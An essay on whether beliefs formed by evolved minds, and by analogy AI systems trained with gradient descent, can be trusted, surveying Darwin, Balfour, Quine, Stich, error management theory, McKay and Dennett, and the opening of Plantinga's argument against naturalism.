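# Can a Mind Shaped by Evolution or Gradient Descent Be Expected to Have Reliable Beliefs?

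## The question and its first answers, from Darwin to the 1980s

Natural selection shaped the human brain, and a training procedure called gradient descent shaped the AI systems that now answer questions in ordinary language. Step by step, selection favors traits that help animals leave more descendants, and gradient descent reduces a system's measured error. Neither process checks whether any belief is true. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about what this means for the reliability of human thought. Some have held that an evolved mind has no good reason to trust itself, and others that selection all but guarantees a mind that is mostly right. The same disagreement can now arise over AI systems.

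### Basic concepts

A belief is a mental state that represents the world as being a certain way, which is its content, and helps to steer what its owner does. If a woman believes that the kitchen tap is leaking, her belief is true if the tap is leaking and false if it isn't. She fetches her toolbox because she has this belief and wants a dry floor. Someone who wanted the kitchen flooded would act differently on the same belief, so nobody can infer beliefs from behaviour without assuming something about desires. Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs in the full sense. But the models do have internal states that carry information about the world and affect what they write, and we can ask how accurate those states are whether or not they count as beliefs.

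A way of forming beliefs is reliable when the great majority of the beliefs it produces are true. Reliability is a property of the method, so one true belief is little evidence of it. Someone who happens to look at a stopped clock at the right moment gets a true belief from an unreliable source. Reliability also varies with the subject, since a person can judge the position of a nearby chair very accurately by sight but the distance of a mountain poorly.

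Calibration concerns degrees of confidence. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability she uses. Someone can be calibrated without being reliable, or the reverse. A person who answers true-or-false questions by tossing a coin, and claims 50% confidence each time, is well calibrated but unreliable. A person who gets 95 out of 100 answers right but feels certain of all of them is reliable but overconfident.

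Natural selection occurs wherever individuals vary, offspring tend to resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. An organism's fitness is its expected success at leaving descendants in its environment. Actual success can differ, since lightning can kill even a very fit animal. Small differences in fitness can have large effects over many generations. Suppose that carriers of a new trait leave 1% more offspring per generation than everyone else in a large population. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation, and by a factor of 1.01^500, or about 145, over 500 generations.

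Gradient descent works on a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The network produces an output, and a formula called the loss measures how far wrong the output was. Calculus then gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. The procedure moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

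new weight = old weight − η × (∂L/∂w)

Here L is the loss, w is the weight, and η is a small number that sets the step size. Training repeats this step an enormous number of times on different examples.

Developers of language models use the procedure in more than one stage. In pretraining, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or part of a word that could come next. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the one that actually came next. The loss is about 0.11 if that probability was 90% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. In reinforcement learning, the network produces whole answers or actions, a person or a program gives them a score, called reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

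Natural selection and gradient descent are blind optimisers, meaning that they improve something step by step according to measured results, with no understanding or plan. Both shape beliefs only through the effects those beliefs have. Selection acts on bodies and what they do, so two animals that behaved alike in every situation and used the same amount of energy would be equally fit even if one had true beliefs and the other false ones. In training, the loss or reward depends only on the output. If the training text contains the sentence "lightning never strikes the same place twice", a network lowers its loss by predicting that falsehood. If a grader mistakes a wrong answer for a right one, reinforcement learning makes the wrong answer more likely.

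Gradient descent calculates how each weight inside the network contributed to the error, whereas natural selection acts only on the success or failure of whole organisms, and mutations arise regardless of need. But the error is still measured in the network's output.

This doesn't settle whether the resulting beliefs are mostly true. Selection produced eyes that focus sharply, without any understanding of optics, because animals with blurred vision did worse. The dispute is about how far selection favors true beliefs in the same way.

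### The form of a debunking argument

People often try to discredit a belief by explaining where it came from. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, set out the general form of the move:

- Causal premise: X explains a person's belief that p.
- Epistemic premise: X is an off-track process.
- Conclusion: the person's belief that p is unjustified.

"Off-track" means that the process does not track the truth. If someone decided what to believe by flipping a coin, nothing would connect the result with the facts. But an off-track process need not be random. Kahane's other example is a doting mother who finds whatever her son does admirable, and would have found the opposite admirable had he done that. Her belief has a regular cause, but that cause operates whether or not the belief is true.

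On some views of justification, a person who doesn't know that a belief came from an off-track process may hold it blamelessly. Once she finds out, she can't rationally go on believing it as before. Philosophers call such a discovery a defeater. This kind is an undermining defeater, because it removes the belief's support without giving evidence that the belief is false. A debunking argument therefore leaves open whether the belief is true. It can also undermine both sides of a dispute, if each side's view turns out to have an off-track origin.

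The causal premise demands more than it seems to, because the full causal history of any belief includes plenty that has nothing to do with truth. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been more musically talented, but nobody doubts relativity for that reason. Kahane requires that the off-track cause leave no room for processes that do track the truth. His example is a speculation that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease. Even if the medical story were correct, the disease might only have drawn Marx's attention to something he had independent reason to believe, or it might have started a belief that good reasons later sustained.

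The schema applies to the human mind as a whole if X is natural selection and p is anything that people believe. The argument then depends on whether selection is off-track, and on whether it leaves room for anything else to track the truth. An older tradition counted a belief's natural origin in its favor. Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, held that a belief deserves more confidence if people form it naturally, before they can reason or take instruction. Kahane observes that this policy is sensible if an all-knowing and benevolent God implanted the tendency to form such beliefs. Henry Sidgwick, writing after Darwin, thought it obvious that Reid's assumption lacked a scientific foundation, but he hesitated to conclude that a natural origin counts against a belief.

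### Darwin's "horrid doubt"

Charles Darwin is the usual starting point for the opposite attitude because of one passage in a letter. William Graham, a philosopher and lecturer in mathematics, had sent him *The Creed of Science*, a book on what the new sciences meant for religion and ethics. In his letter *To William Graham 3 July 1881*, Darwin thanked him warmly and then listed some disagreements. He mainly disagreed with Graham's claim that the existence of natural laws implies purpose. He pointed out that gravitation holds on the moon, where he saw no need for any purpose.

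Darwin then conceded that he shared Graham's view that the universe is not the result of chance, calling it his "inward conviction". But he wrote that "the horrid doubt always arises" whether the convictions of the human mind, which developed from the mind of lower animals, "are of any value or at all trustworthy". He asked whether anyone would trust the convictions of a monkey's mind, if a monkey has any. He then moved on to the importance of great men in science.

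So Darwin's doubt arose from a conviction about whether the universe as a whole has a purpose. Critics have complained for years that people quote the passage without this context. *You and me, baby, ain't nothing but mammals* (2010), on the blog Evolving Thoughts, calls the practice "somewhat disingenuous", arguing that Darwin was wondering whether we can know anything about God and did not question our knowledge of nature.

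Wollen (2021), in *Darwin's "horrid" doubt, in context*, tested that reading against Darwin's other writings and found the same pattern each time. In 1860 Darwin told the American botanist Asa Gray that the question of design was too profound for the human intellect, and that a dog might as well speculate on the mind of Newton. In the autobiography he began in 1876, he wrote that he felt driven towards the idea of an intelligent First Cause, then asked whether a mind with such low origins can be trusted when it draws "such grand conclusions".

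The best evidence comes from eight weeks after the letter to Graham. Darwin, in *To T. H. Farrer 28 August 1881*, again said that the mind refuses to see the universe as the outcome of chance, and again drew back, because he could put little or no faith in "the so-called intuitions of the human mind". In the same sentence he added that this mind had developed, "as I cannot doubt", from one such as animals possess. A man who thought that evolution discredited all human beliefs could hardly have written that. Wollen concludes that the doubt covered abstruse metaphysical and theological beliefs, and beliefs that rest on intuition without evidence. The conclusion looks right. (Wollen's further suggestion, that Darwin trusted perception and memory, is an inference from Darwin's confidence in science, but a fair one.)

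Graham immediately questioned whether Darwin was entitled to stop where he did. In his reply, *From William Graham*, written before 5 August 1881, he said that he could imagine all sorts of arguments against human intuitions, including that people cannot check them against a consensus, as they can check what they see and hear. But he could not see how evolution strengthened any of those arguments. The power of reasoning also developed from the minds of animals, he argued, and surely nobody thought it suspect for that reason, so the faculty that supplies reasoning with its data should not be suspect either. Graham meant this as a defence of intuition, but a reader who did find animal ancestry suspicious could use the same comparison to doubt reasoning too.

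Darwin's reason for doubt also differs from the one later philosophers have used. He was troubled that our minds descend from much simpler ones. That reason is weak on its own, since a good telescope may be the last in a long line of bad ones. He did not argue in the letter that selection favors survival regardless of whether beliefs are true. The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who named a much wider worry "Darwin's Doubt" in 1993, has since acknowledged that Darwin was probably thinking of religious and philosophical convictions.

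### Balfour's argument and its successors

Arthur Balfour, a future British prime minister, had already published a worry that applied to beliefs on any subject in *A Defence of Philosophic Doubt* (1879). The selection *Arthur James Balfour as Philosopher and Thinker* (1912) reprints the main passages. He started from the familiar observation that the sons of Christians usually become Christians and the sons of Muslims usually become Muslims, far more often than they would if everyone compared the evidence impartially. He argued that people have therefore always known that "there were causes of belief which were not reasons".

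Balfour thought science had greatly enlarged the share of such causes. Even when a man tries to go by the evidence, his upbringing and circumstances determine what strikes him as evidence. According to physiology, his thinking depends on his body, which in turn depends on inheritance and environment, and the theory of evolution joins these facts into a single account.

Balfour argued that good reasoning protects a belief from error only if the reasoning starts from true premises. The most basic premises lack this protection because they are not inferred from anything else. Error is common, so the causes that promote true belief must be limited or counteracted by other causes, and Balfour found no reason to think that fundamental beliefs are especially protected from error. The evolutionist therefore uses fundamental beliefs to infer that a natural order exists, then has to admit that this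 order makes those beliefs doubtful. Balfour called this "a position which is self-destructive". He compared the evolutionist to an astronomer whose theory assumes that his planet is at rest but implies that it moves.

Balfour foresaw the obvious objection that science claims only to be probable. He replied that a system cannot even be probable if it would contradict itself on becoming certain. This is the weakest step in his case. The claim that nobody is certain of anything, for example, would be false if someone became certain of it, yet a sensible person might think it very likely. The philosopher Oppy argues in *Anti-Naturalistic Arguments from Reason* that a believer in evolution need not treat any of the starting premises as certain. The believer only has to find them more plausible than their rivals, and can be as close to 100% confident in them as they like without being certain.

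Without the demand for certainty, Balfour's argument depends on how likely our ultimate beliefs are to be wrong. He himself wrote of "a distinct probability", of uncertain amount, that any given ultimate belief is erroneous. If that probability is small, scientists can carry on with their ordinary modesty, but if it is a half or more, they have a serious problem. Balfour also thought the difficulty faces not just evolutionary theory but any theory on which all beliefs have natural causes and the ultimate ones have causes of a kind that often produces error.

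Several twentieth-century writers, whose arguments Oppy traces, argued from natural causation alone, without appealing to evolution. In a book of essays first published in 1927, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote that if the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determined his thoughts, he had no reason to suppose his beliefs true, and hence no reason to suppose that his brain consisted of atoms. (Oppy doubts that Haldane meant this as an attack on a naturalistic view of evolution.) C. S. Lewis argued in 1947 that if nature is all there is, every thought results from irrational causes. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe criticised the argument the next year, and Lewis later changed "irrational" to "non-rational". Oppy's objection applies to both wordings. A tree in his backyard sometimes causes him to think that there is a tree there, and the belief is no worse because the tree is not rational.

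That objection seems decisive, and Kahane's schema shows why. Saying that a belief has a natural cause supplies a causal premise at most. The epistemic premise, that the cause is off-track, needs its own argument, because a purely physical process, such as a pocket calculator's, can still give correct answers.

Richard Taylor came closer to the real issue in 1963. He argued that a traveller who sees stones on a hillside spelling out a welcome to Wales would be irrational to take them as evidence of having reached Wales while supposing that they fell into that pattern by accident. It would be similarly irrational, he thought, to rely on our senses for information about the world while supposing that purposeless forces produced them. Taylor was right that evidence needs some connection with what it is evidence of. Oppy answers that natural selection supplies this connection without any purpose,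 because animals whose senses informed them about their surroundings did better than animals whose senses misinformed them.

### The case for confidence

Well before Plantinga wrote, prominent philosophers had given much the same answer, often in a single sentence. W. V. Quine's version came from an old puzzle about induction, the practice of expecting new cases to resemble old ones. Everything resembles everything else in some way, so a creature that learns from experience must already treat some resemblances as more important than others. The puzzle is why the resemblances it favors should suit the world. In a passage from "Natural Kinds" reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine described the sense of similarity as part of our animal endowment. He wrote that it is presumably a product of natural selection insofar as it fits nature's regularities well enough to give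 us reasonable success.

In his best-known statement of the idea, from 1969, he said that animals whose inductions are persistently wrong tend to die without leaving offspring, a tendency he called "pathetic but praiseworthy". Nanay (2023), in *The selective advantage of representing correctly*, groups this with two later remarks. Jerry Fodor wrote in 1981 that Darwinian selection guarantees that organisms "either know the elements of logic" or end up dead. Daniel Dennett wrote in 1987: "Natural selection guarantees that most of an organism's beliefs will be true." Nanay reports that versions of the idea were once standard among philosophers of mind.

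Spelled out, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Beliefs guide action. An animal that wants berries goes where it takes the berries to be.
2. True beliefs guide action better than false ones. If the berries are where the animal thinks they are, going there will get them; if they aren't, it needs luck.
3. Individuals differ in how they form beliefs, and offspring inherit some of the difference.
4. So individuals with more accurate ways of forming beliefs leave more descendants, and over many generations selection removes the rest.

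The argument works even if errors are rarely fatal. If a forager misjudges slightly more often than its neighbours and raises 1% fewer young as a result, its line will lose out to theirs, as the arithmetic given earlier shows. The argument also allows for true beliefs that don't help and false ones that do. Nanay gives the case of someone who correctly believes that there is a tiger ahead but also believes that tigers are harmless and love being teased. The true belief does this person no good. If someone mistakes a chocolate cake for a tiger and also thinks tigers are delicious, the two false beliefs lead to a good meal. Because of such cases, the argument has to be about how well ways of forming beliefs work over many situations, and would fail as a claim about single beliefs.

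The three philosophers made different claims. Quine's remark rules out only creatures that are always or nearly always wrong. It is consistent with a creature that is wrong a third of the time, or that judges fruit well and stars badly. Fodor's claim is about elementary logic. Only Dennett came close to claiming general reliability, and he allowed that a design that leads to false beliefs might be advantageous in rare circumstances.

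"Guarantees" is also too strong a word for both Fodor's and Dennett's claims. Selection can only favour variants that happen to arise. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so extra accuracy may use more energy than it helps an animal gain. In small populations, useful variants disappear by chance. A more defensible claim is that we can expect a good deal of accuracy where accuracy has usually helped. This is still a substantial answer to Balfour, because it gives a reason to think that basic beliefs about everyday things are unlikely to be wrong.

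Quine's argument covers only some beliefs, however. Our ancestors' survival depended on judging where the water was, how far a branch would bend and what a rival was about to do, but not on their opinions about the origin of the universe. The four steps give no reason to trust opinions of that kind, so someone could consistently accept Quine's argument and share Darwin's doubt as Darwin meant it.

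Scientific theories raise a harder question, since no early human needed a correct theory of atoms. Quine's reply is that a person's sense of similarity changes as they grow up, and eventually gives way to standards that suit theoretical science and are far removed from the original animal sense. On this view, selection provides the starting equipment and inquiry corrects it. The equipment only needs to be good enough for correction to begin, which is a weaker requirement than that most beliefs be true. Balfour would have asked what justifies trusting corrections that rely on the same equipment.

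The second step, the claim that true beliefs guide action better, is the more immediate problem. Stephen Stich attacked it by pointing out that some errors do far more harm than others. Patricia Churchland, a philosopher who works on the brain, challenged it on biological grounds in "Epistemology in the Age of Neuroscience" (1987). In her account, a nervous system enables an animal to succeed at what she called the four F's: feeding, fleeing, fighting and reproducing. Its chief task is to get the parts of the body where they should be for the animal to survive. A more elaborate way of representing the world is an advantage so long as it suits the animal's way of life and improves its chances of survival. Truth, she wrote, "definitely takes the hindmost", meaning that it comes last.

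Churchland wanted philosophers to study knowledge with the help of neuroscience and to stop treating all thought as a matter of sentences and logic. She was not telling people to distrust their brains, though Plantinga later used her remark for a sceptical argument. Her remark still exposes an assumption in the case for confidence. A frog that snaps at any small, dark, moving thing gets fed if most such things in its pond are flies, and we can explain its success without crediting it with any true beliefs about flies. To infer true belief from good control of the body, we also have to assume that an animal that copes well with many different situations must, by and large, represent them as they are.

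## When a false belief is worth more than a true one, 1990 to 2011

Stephen Stich gave the objection about harmful errors its best-known form in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990). He offered two reasons why evolution need not produce reliable ways of forming beliefs: the most reliable way may not be the fittest, and selection doesn't always produce the fittest design. The first reason applies however powerful selection is, so it directly challenges the claim that true beliefs guide action better.

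Stich had already illustrated it with rats in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (1985). The psychologist John Garcia and his co-workers gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour and then enough radiation to make them ill. After a single episode the rats strongly avoided that flavour. Other laboratories got the same result when the radiation came as much as 12 hours after the meal. The rats developed no dislike of the cage, or of food pellets of an unusual size. If we credit the rats with a belief, it is that anything with that flavour will make them deathly ill.

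In the laboratory the belief is false, because the radiation caused the illness. Stich suspected that such beliefs are usually false in the wild too, since rats probably catch most of their illnesses from viruses and bacteria that don't travel in food. He had no figures but argued that he didn't need them. If his guess were right, biologists would not be puzzled, because a rat loses little by avoiding a harmless food and may die from eating a poisonous one. Stich wrote in the 1990 book, in a sentence Nanay quotes, that "natural selection does not care about truth; it cares only about reproductive success". The philosopher Richard Feldman thought that Stich read too much into psychological experiments in some of his criticisms, but agreed that selection need not favour mainly reliable ways of forming beliefs.

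### The arithmetic of unequal errors

Suppose that a small animal hears a rustle in the grass and must run or stay. If it stays and there is a predator, it loses 99 units of fitness. If it runs and there is nothing there, it loses 1 unit, in energy and feeding time. The other two outcomes cost nothing. If p is the chance that a predator made the noise, then:

expected cost of staying = 99p

expected cost of running = 1 − p

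Running is cheaper whenever 1 − p is less than 99p, which means whenever p is above 1%.

If the animal hears 1,000 rustles, each with a 2% chance of being a predator, about 20 will be predators. An animal that always stays loses 20 × 99 = 1,980 units, and one that always runs loses 980. Always running is much better, even though 98% of the flights are false alarms. If the animal runs because it believes a predator is there, 98% of those beliefs are false.

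This animal is very reliable in one sense, since it never misses a predator. Nanay uses the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's distinction between two kinds of reliability. "Cartesian" reliability is the probability that a belief is true, given that the animal holds it, which is 2% here. "Jamesian" reliability is the probability that the animal believes something, given that it is true, which is 100%. With evidence of a fixed quality, an animal can usually improve one only by giving up some of the other, and the best balance depends on its surroundings. Where running burns a lot of energy and food is scarce, a jumpy mouse will lose out to a calmer one. But whether most of a creature's beliefs are true depends on its Cartesian reliability, which is very low for the jumpy animal.

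Animals often face situations in which one kind of error does more harm than another. If that were enough to make false beliefs advantageous, Dennett would be wrong to say that they are rarely advantageous. But there is a better reply to Stich.

### Cautious action without false belief

A second animal could hear the same rustles, believe each time that there is a 2% chance of a predator, and run whenever the chance exceeds 1%. It would run on the same 1,000 occasions and lose the same 980 units, but its beliefs would be perfectly calibrated. If one kind of mistake is more harmful than another, that favours cautious action but doesn't by itself favour false belief.

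The psychologist Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett made this point central to *The evolution of misbelief* (2009), a survey of false beliefs that might have helped our ancestors. They borrowed an example from the philosopher Michael Bratman. People look before crossing a road even when they are almost sure that no car is coming. Looking shows only that they think a car might be coming. If a pedestrian had to guess whether a car was coming, and would die if she was wrong either way, she would guess that the road was empty. Her choice reveals her opinion only when the two errors are equally bad. By the same reasoning, an animal that refuses a strange berry may have no settled view about whether the berry is poisonous. This also weakens Stich's rat example, because rats that accurately judged the risk to be modest might still avoid the food.

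An accurate belief has a further advantage if the animal uses it for more than one decision. Suppose the animal must also decide whether to abandon its burrow. It loses 50 if it leaves needlessly and 99 if it stays near a real predator. By the same calculation as before, it should leave only if the chance of a predator is above about 34%. An animal that puts the chance at 2% will run from the rustle but keep its burrow, while one that simply believes there is a predator will run and also abandon its burrow, needlessly in 98 cases out of 100.

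In *When is it Selectively Advantageous to Have True Beliefs?*, the philosopher Christopher Stephens (2001) modelled creatures whose beliefs and desires are separate. He concluded that selection favours reliable methods of inference in a broad range of circumstances, though not all. The separation matters because an animal's strong desire to avoid predators can make it cautious even if it doesn't overestimate how many there are.

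So Stich's argument needs a further reason why the caution should end up in the belief. One possible reason is that following the second animal's rule takes tissue, energy and time, because the brain has to estimate a probability, update it and compare it with a threshold. A simpler brain might have only two states, one that makes the animal run and one that lets it stay. Selection will then make the first state switch on too easily, because there is no separate rule to adjust. But it is hard to say that this state means "there is a predator". If it switches on at a 2% chance of a predator and does nothing except make the animal run, "there may be a predator" describes it at least as well, and that would be true.

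Another reason is that finer distinctions bring more chances of error. Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, first confirm the ordinary view: if all the animals in a population are answering the same question, and each does better by getting it right, then those with lower error rates are fitter. They then compare two frogs that ask different questions. The safe frog has a single belief, "fly or pellet", whenever either one passes. It is never wrong, but it always eats. The risky frog tries to tell flies from pellets, makes mistakes, and eats only what it takes for a fly. The risky frog does better when

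c × s₂ × (1 − e₂) > b × s₁ × e₁

The harm from eating a pellet is c, and the benefit of eating a fly is b. A pellet passes with probability s₂ and a fly with probability s₁. The error rates are e₂ for pellets and e₁ for flies. The left side is the harm the risky frog avoids by refusing pellets, and the right side is the benefit it loses by refusing flies. In one of Roche and Sober's examples, pellets are five times as common as flies, c is 80 and b is 2. The risky frog then wins even if it misidentifies 99% of what it sees.

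That example is less alarming than it looks. With those numbers, the safe frog would do best to stop eating altogether. The risky frog does better than a frog that eats nothing only if it errs less than about once in 200 times. The example still supports a milder conclusion, that a creature that forms useful opinions will sometimes be wrong, and may still do better than one that is never wrong because it hardly distinguishes anything.

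In *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, Wilkins and Griffiths reply directly to Stich's slogan. They argue that it makes no sense to ask whether selection favours fitness or truth, because tracking the truth is one way of being fit, as efficient breathing is. The human brain makes up about 2% of body mass but uses about 20% of the body's oxygen. It must contribute enough to fitness to offset that use, and they see no plausible basic function for it other than tracking the truth. They propose that evolved creatures get as much relevant truth as their resources allow and tolerate no more error than they need to.

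They are right that fitness and truth are not competing goals. But on their definition, an animal could count as tracking the truth optimally while 98% of its beliefs about predators were false, if it lacked the resources to do better. Their argument explains why brains carry information about the world, but not how often the resulting beliefs are true. Nanay gives up the general claim that selection favours correct representation, but keeps it for the representations that directly guide movement, such as where an apple is, how big it is and how heavy. The jumpy mouse fits this view well, because it can be wrong about the cat nearly every time but needs to be right about where its hole is.

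### Error management theory

Psychologists developed Stich's idea into a research programme called error management theory, which Martie Haselton and David Buss set out in 2000 and Haselton and Daniel Nettle extended in 2006. According to the theory, where one kind of mistake consistently harmed fitness more than the other over evolutionary history, selection produced a bias towards the less harmful mistake, even if this increased the total number of mistakes. Haselton and Nettle concluded that the mind shows "good design, although it is design for fitness maximization, not truth preservation".

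McKay and Dennett describe courtship as the theory's best-known application. An ancestral man who wrongly thought a woman was interested wasted some effort, but one who missed real interest lost a chance to reproduce. A woman who wrongly trusted a man's commitment could be left to raise a child alone, whereas doubting a sincere man mainly caused delay. The theory therefore predicts that men will overestimate women's sexual interest and that women will underestimate men's commitment, and studies have reported both patterns. Other studies report that people expect approaching sounds to arrive sooner than they do and overestimate the risk that food is contaminated.

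These findings are evidence of biased responses, but many of them don't show biased belief. People in Paul Rozin's experiments on disgust were reluctant to touch things that looked revolting but were clean. McKay and Dennett doubt that they believed the objects were contaminated. The same may be true of many judgments of danger. A man who says that a woman is attracted to him at least appears to be stating a belief, so the courtship findings are better evidence for the theory's stronger reading. As the road-crossing example suggests, researchers could test that reading by making the two errors equally harmful and seeing whether the bias remains.

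Haselton and Buss replied that actually holding a false belief may produce the useful behaviour more effectively than following a cautious rule would. McKay and Dennett answered that this depends on which takes fewer resources or is easier for a brain to implement, and that nobody can settle it without knowing more about the mechanisms. That seems fair, and it means the theory doesn't yet give a reason to expect mostly false beliefs, even where one kind of error does much more harm than the other.

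### Overconfidence

"The evolution of overconfidence", published by Dominic Johnson and James Fowler in *Nature* in 2011, makes a mathematical case for one kind of false belief. In their model, two individuals can each claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, it gets the resource without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses an amount c, and the stronger takes the resource. Each individual makes a claim if it thinks it is the stronger, but it sees its rival's strength imperfectly and may have inherited a tendency to overrate or underrate its own. Johnson and Fowler found that overconfidence spreads as long as r is large enough compared with c, and that unbiased self-assessment is stable only under limited conditions.

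To see why, suppose the resource is worth 10 and a fight takes 2 from each side, whoever wins. Someone with a 40% chance of beating a rival can expect to gain 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2 by fighting, and fighting is worthwhile at any chance above 20%. But individuals in the model make a claim only if they think they are stronger, which in effect means a chance above 50%. An accurate individual therefore passes up many worthwhile fights that an overconfident one enters by mistake. Claiming is even more worthwhile if the rival might back down.

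Here again, a different rule of action would work just as well. Someone who overestimates their own strength by some amount makes exactly the same claims as someone who knows their strength and claims unless the rival seems stronger by more than that amount. In the model, boldness is an advantage when prizes are large. It takes the form of overconfidence because every individual follows the same timid rule and only self-assessment varies.

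A false belief would have an advantage of its own if other people could detect what someone believes. The biologist Robert Trivers suggested in 1976 that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better, since a liar who believes the lie shows no signs of lying. Critics pointed out that someone who believes his own lie about where the food is can't find it himself. McKay and Dennett knew of no direct evidence for Trivers's theory. In a preliminary study by McKay and colleagues, strangers met briefly and then played a game in which each could cooperate with or exploit the other. When players chose a partner for a round with doubled stakes, they were less likely to pick people who scored high on self-deception.

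A later simulation showed that false beliefs can also be useful by promoting cooperation. Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz (2014), in *Evolving useful delusions*, placed 500 agents in a network where each had three neighbours. Neighbours played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. Agents inherited beliefs about the game's payoffs and acted rationally on them, but the real payoffs determined who reproduced. When agents gained about 4.3 times as much from receiving cooperation as they lost by giving it, none ended up with correct beliefs, and most believed in payoffs that made cooperating the only rational choice. When they gained only about 2.1 times as much, most evolved roughly correct beliefs.

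So useful misrepresentation depended on a friendly environment. It also isn't clear that the agents had false beliefs. Kaznatcheev and his co-authors allow that the inherited payoffs could stand for emotions such as a dislike of inequality. An agent that understood the game perfectly but cared about its neighbours could behave the same way. Models of whether perception itself should be tuned to payoffs address a related but separate question.

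### The search for adaptive misbelief

McKay and Dennett set three conditions for a false belief that evolution favours. First, it must help systematically, which rules out flukes. In one of Stich's examples, a traveller dies in a plane crash because he was right about the departure time and caught his flight. A mistake about the time would have saved him. Second, it must be a real belief, rather than a cautious policy or a gut reaction. Third, the belief itself must produce the benefit. A smoke alarm that goes off too easily may be better than one that misses fires, but the false alarms themselves bring no benefit.

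Most of their candidates for false beliefs that aid reproduction failed. Delusions can comfort people. A musician left paralysed by a car accident became convinced that his former partner was still faithful to him, and his doctor thought the delusion protected him from despair. But comfort doesn't necessarily help people reproduce, and most delusions look like mental malfunctions. Belief in watchful gods might have kept people honest by making them fear punishment. In one experiment, students cheated less after hearing that a ghost had recently appeared in the room. But the experimenters hadn't recorded who believed in ghosts, so the story may have reduced cheating just by making students uneasy.

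Placebos failed as an example for a subtler reason. On the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey's account, the body holds back immune responses that use a lot of resources until there are signs that help has arrived. A sugar pill triggers this mechanism, which evolved when such signs were mostly genuine, so selection never favoured the false belief.

Only positive illusions, meaning unrealistically favourable beliefs about oneself, one's future or one's family, passed the test. In one study 95% of people rated their partner above the average partner on qualities such as intelligence and warmth. In another, 86% of parents credited their own child with more good qualities than the average child. McKay and Dennett suggested that such beliefs help couples to stay together and care for their children. For health, they relied partly on a study from the late 1980s of men who had been diagnosed with AIDS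 for about a year. Those who scored high on realistic acceptance of death typically died nine months sooner than those who scored low, even after the researchers allowed for age, symptoms and time since diagnosis. (Men who sensed a decline that those measures missed might also have accepted death more readily, which would give the same result.)

In commentaries published with the survey, critics disagreed about how often false beliefs are adaptive. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, in *It is likely misbelief never has a function* (2010), questioned whether even positive illusions met the conditions. Wilson and Lynn (2010) thought that adaptive belief systems rely heavily on false beliefs, but found the case for positive illusions weak. Other critics noted that studies find the illusions more reliably in Western societies, that people also underrate themselves in systematic ways, and that most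 people really can be better than average. If a few terrible drivers drag the average down, most drivers are above it. McKay and Dennett replied that most people also rate themselves above average on traits without such a lopsided distribution. They conceded that more research was needed on whether the illusions occur where they would have helped our ancestors.

The health evidence was already weaker than McKay and Dennett's survey suggested. They cited a finding that women who coped with breast cancer through denial were more likely to remain free of it. But in a 2002 *BMJ* review, Mark Petticrew and colleagues had found little consistent evidence that any coping style affects cancer survival or recurrence. The favourable results tended to come from small or flawed studies.

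Later work also separated a high opinion of oneself from an inflated one, which earlier studies had often treated as the same thing. A person who thinks highly of herself may be right. Sarah Humberg and colleagues, in *Is Accurate, Positive, or Inflated Self-Perception Most Advantageous for Psychological Adjustment?* (2019), used five studies that measured people's reasoning or vocabulary as well as their opinion of it. For most measures of adjustment, the best predictor was how highly people rated themselves, whether or not the rating was inflated. Overrating had some specific effects of its own. The results were also evidence against the idea that adjustment depends on accurate self-knowledge, and against the popular suggestion that a slight exaggeration is best.

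McKay and Dennett had argued that if a good opinion of oneself helps whether or not it is true, selection could favour forming such opinions without regard to the evidence. Truth and usefulness do differ here, but only for a small group of flattering beliefs. Boudry and Vlerick (2014), in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, agree that directly adaptive false beliefs are hard to find. They endorse McKay and Dennett's conclusion that, although selection favours only survival and reproduction, true beliefs usually promote both.

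## Plantinga's argument that evolution without God undermines itself, 1993 to 2011

Alvin Plantinga agrees that selection favours only survival and reproduction. He denies that people who believe in evolution but not in God are entitled to assume that true beliefs usually promote both. He first published his argument in 1991, and the best-known version is in the last chapter of *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), a book about what turns true belief into knowledge. He concluded that nobody who understands the argument can rationally believe both that we evolved and that there is nothing like God. In an interview excerpted in First Things' *Plantinga on Naturalism and Evolution*, he called the basic idea "far from being original". It resembles Balfour's, but Plantinga also tried to work out how likely a mind with our origins is to be reliable, which Balfour did not.

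### The argument in outline

In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, Plantinga uses R for the proposition that our cognitive faculties, such as memory, perception and reasoning, are reliable. N is naturalism, which he defines as the view that there is no such person as God or anything like God. This goes further than atheism, since a follower of Hegel could reject God but believe in an Absolute too much like God for a naturalist to accept. E is the proposition that we evolved in the way current theory describes. P(R/N&E) is the probability that our faculties are reliable, given that naturalism and evolution are both true. He means an objective probability, which doesn't depend on how confident anyone feels.

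The argument goes like this:

1. P(R/N&E) is low, or nobody can tell what it is.
2. Someone who believes N and E, and sees that step 1 is true, has a defeater for R.
3. Someone with a defeater for R has a defeater for every belief her faculties produce, which means all her beliefs.
4. N and E are among those beliefs, so she has a defeater for them too.
5. She can't get rid of the defeater by further argument, because she would have to trust the same faculties to follow it.

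So she can't rationally accept N and E together.

The second step may seem odd if the probability is merely unknown, or "inscrutable", as Plantinga puts it. Plantinga (2000), in *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, an extract from his book *Warranted Christian Belief*, offers a comparison. A space traveller lands on a distant planet and finds something like a radio, which produces English sentences about things she can't check, such as whether Caesar ate eggs on the morning he crossed the Rubicon. She is impressed and believes them. Then she realises that she has no idea who or what made the device, or whether it has a purpose. She has no evidence that the sentences are false, but she no longer has any reason to believe them. (In other versions he uses a thermometer from a factory whose owner sabotages some of its products.)

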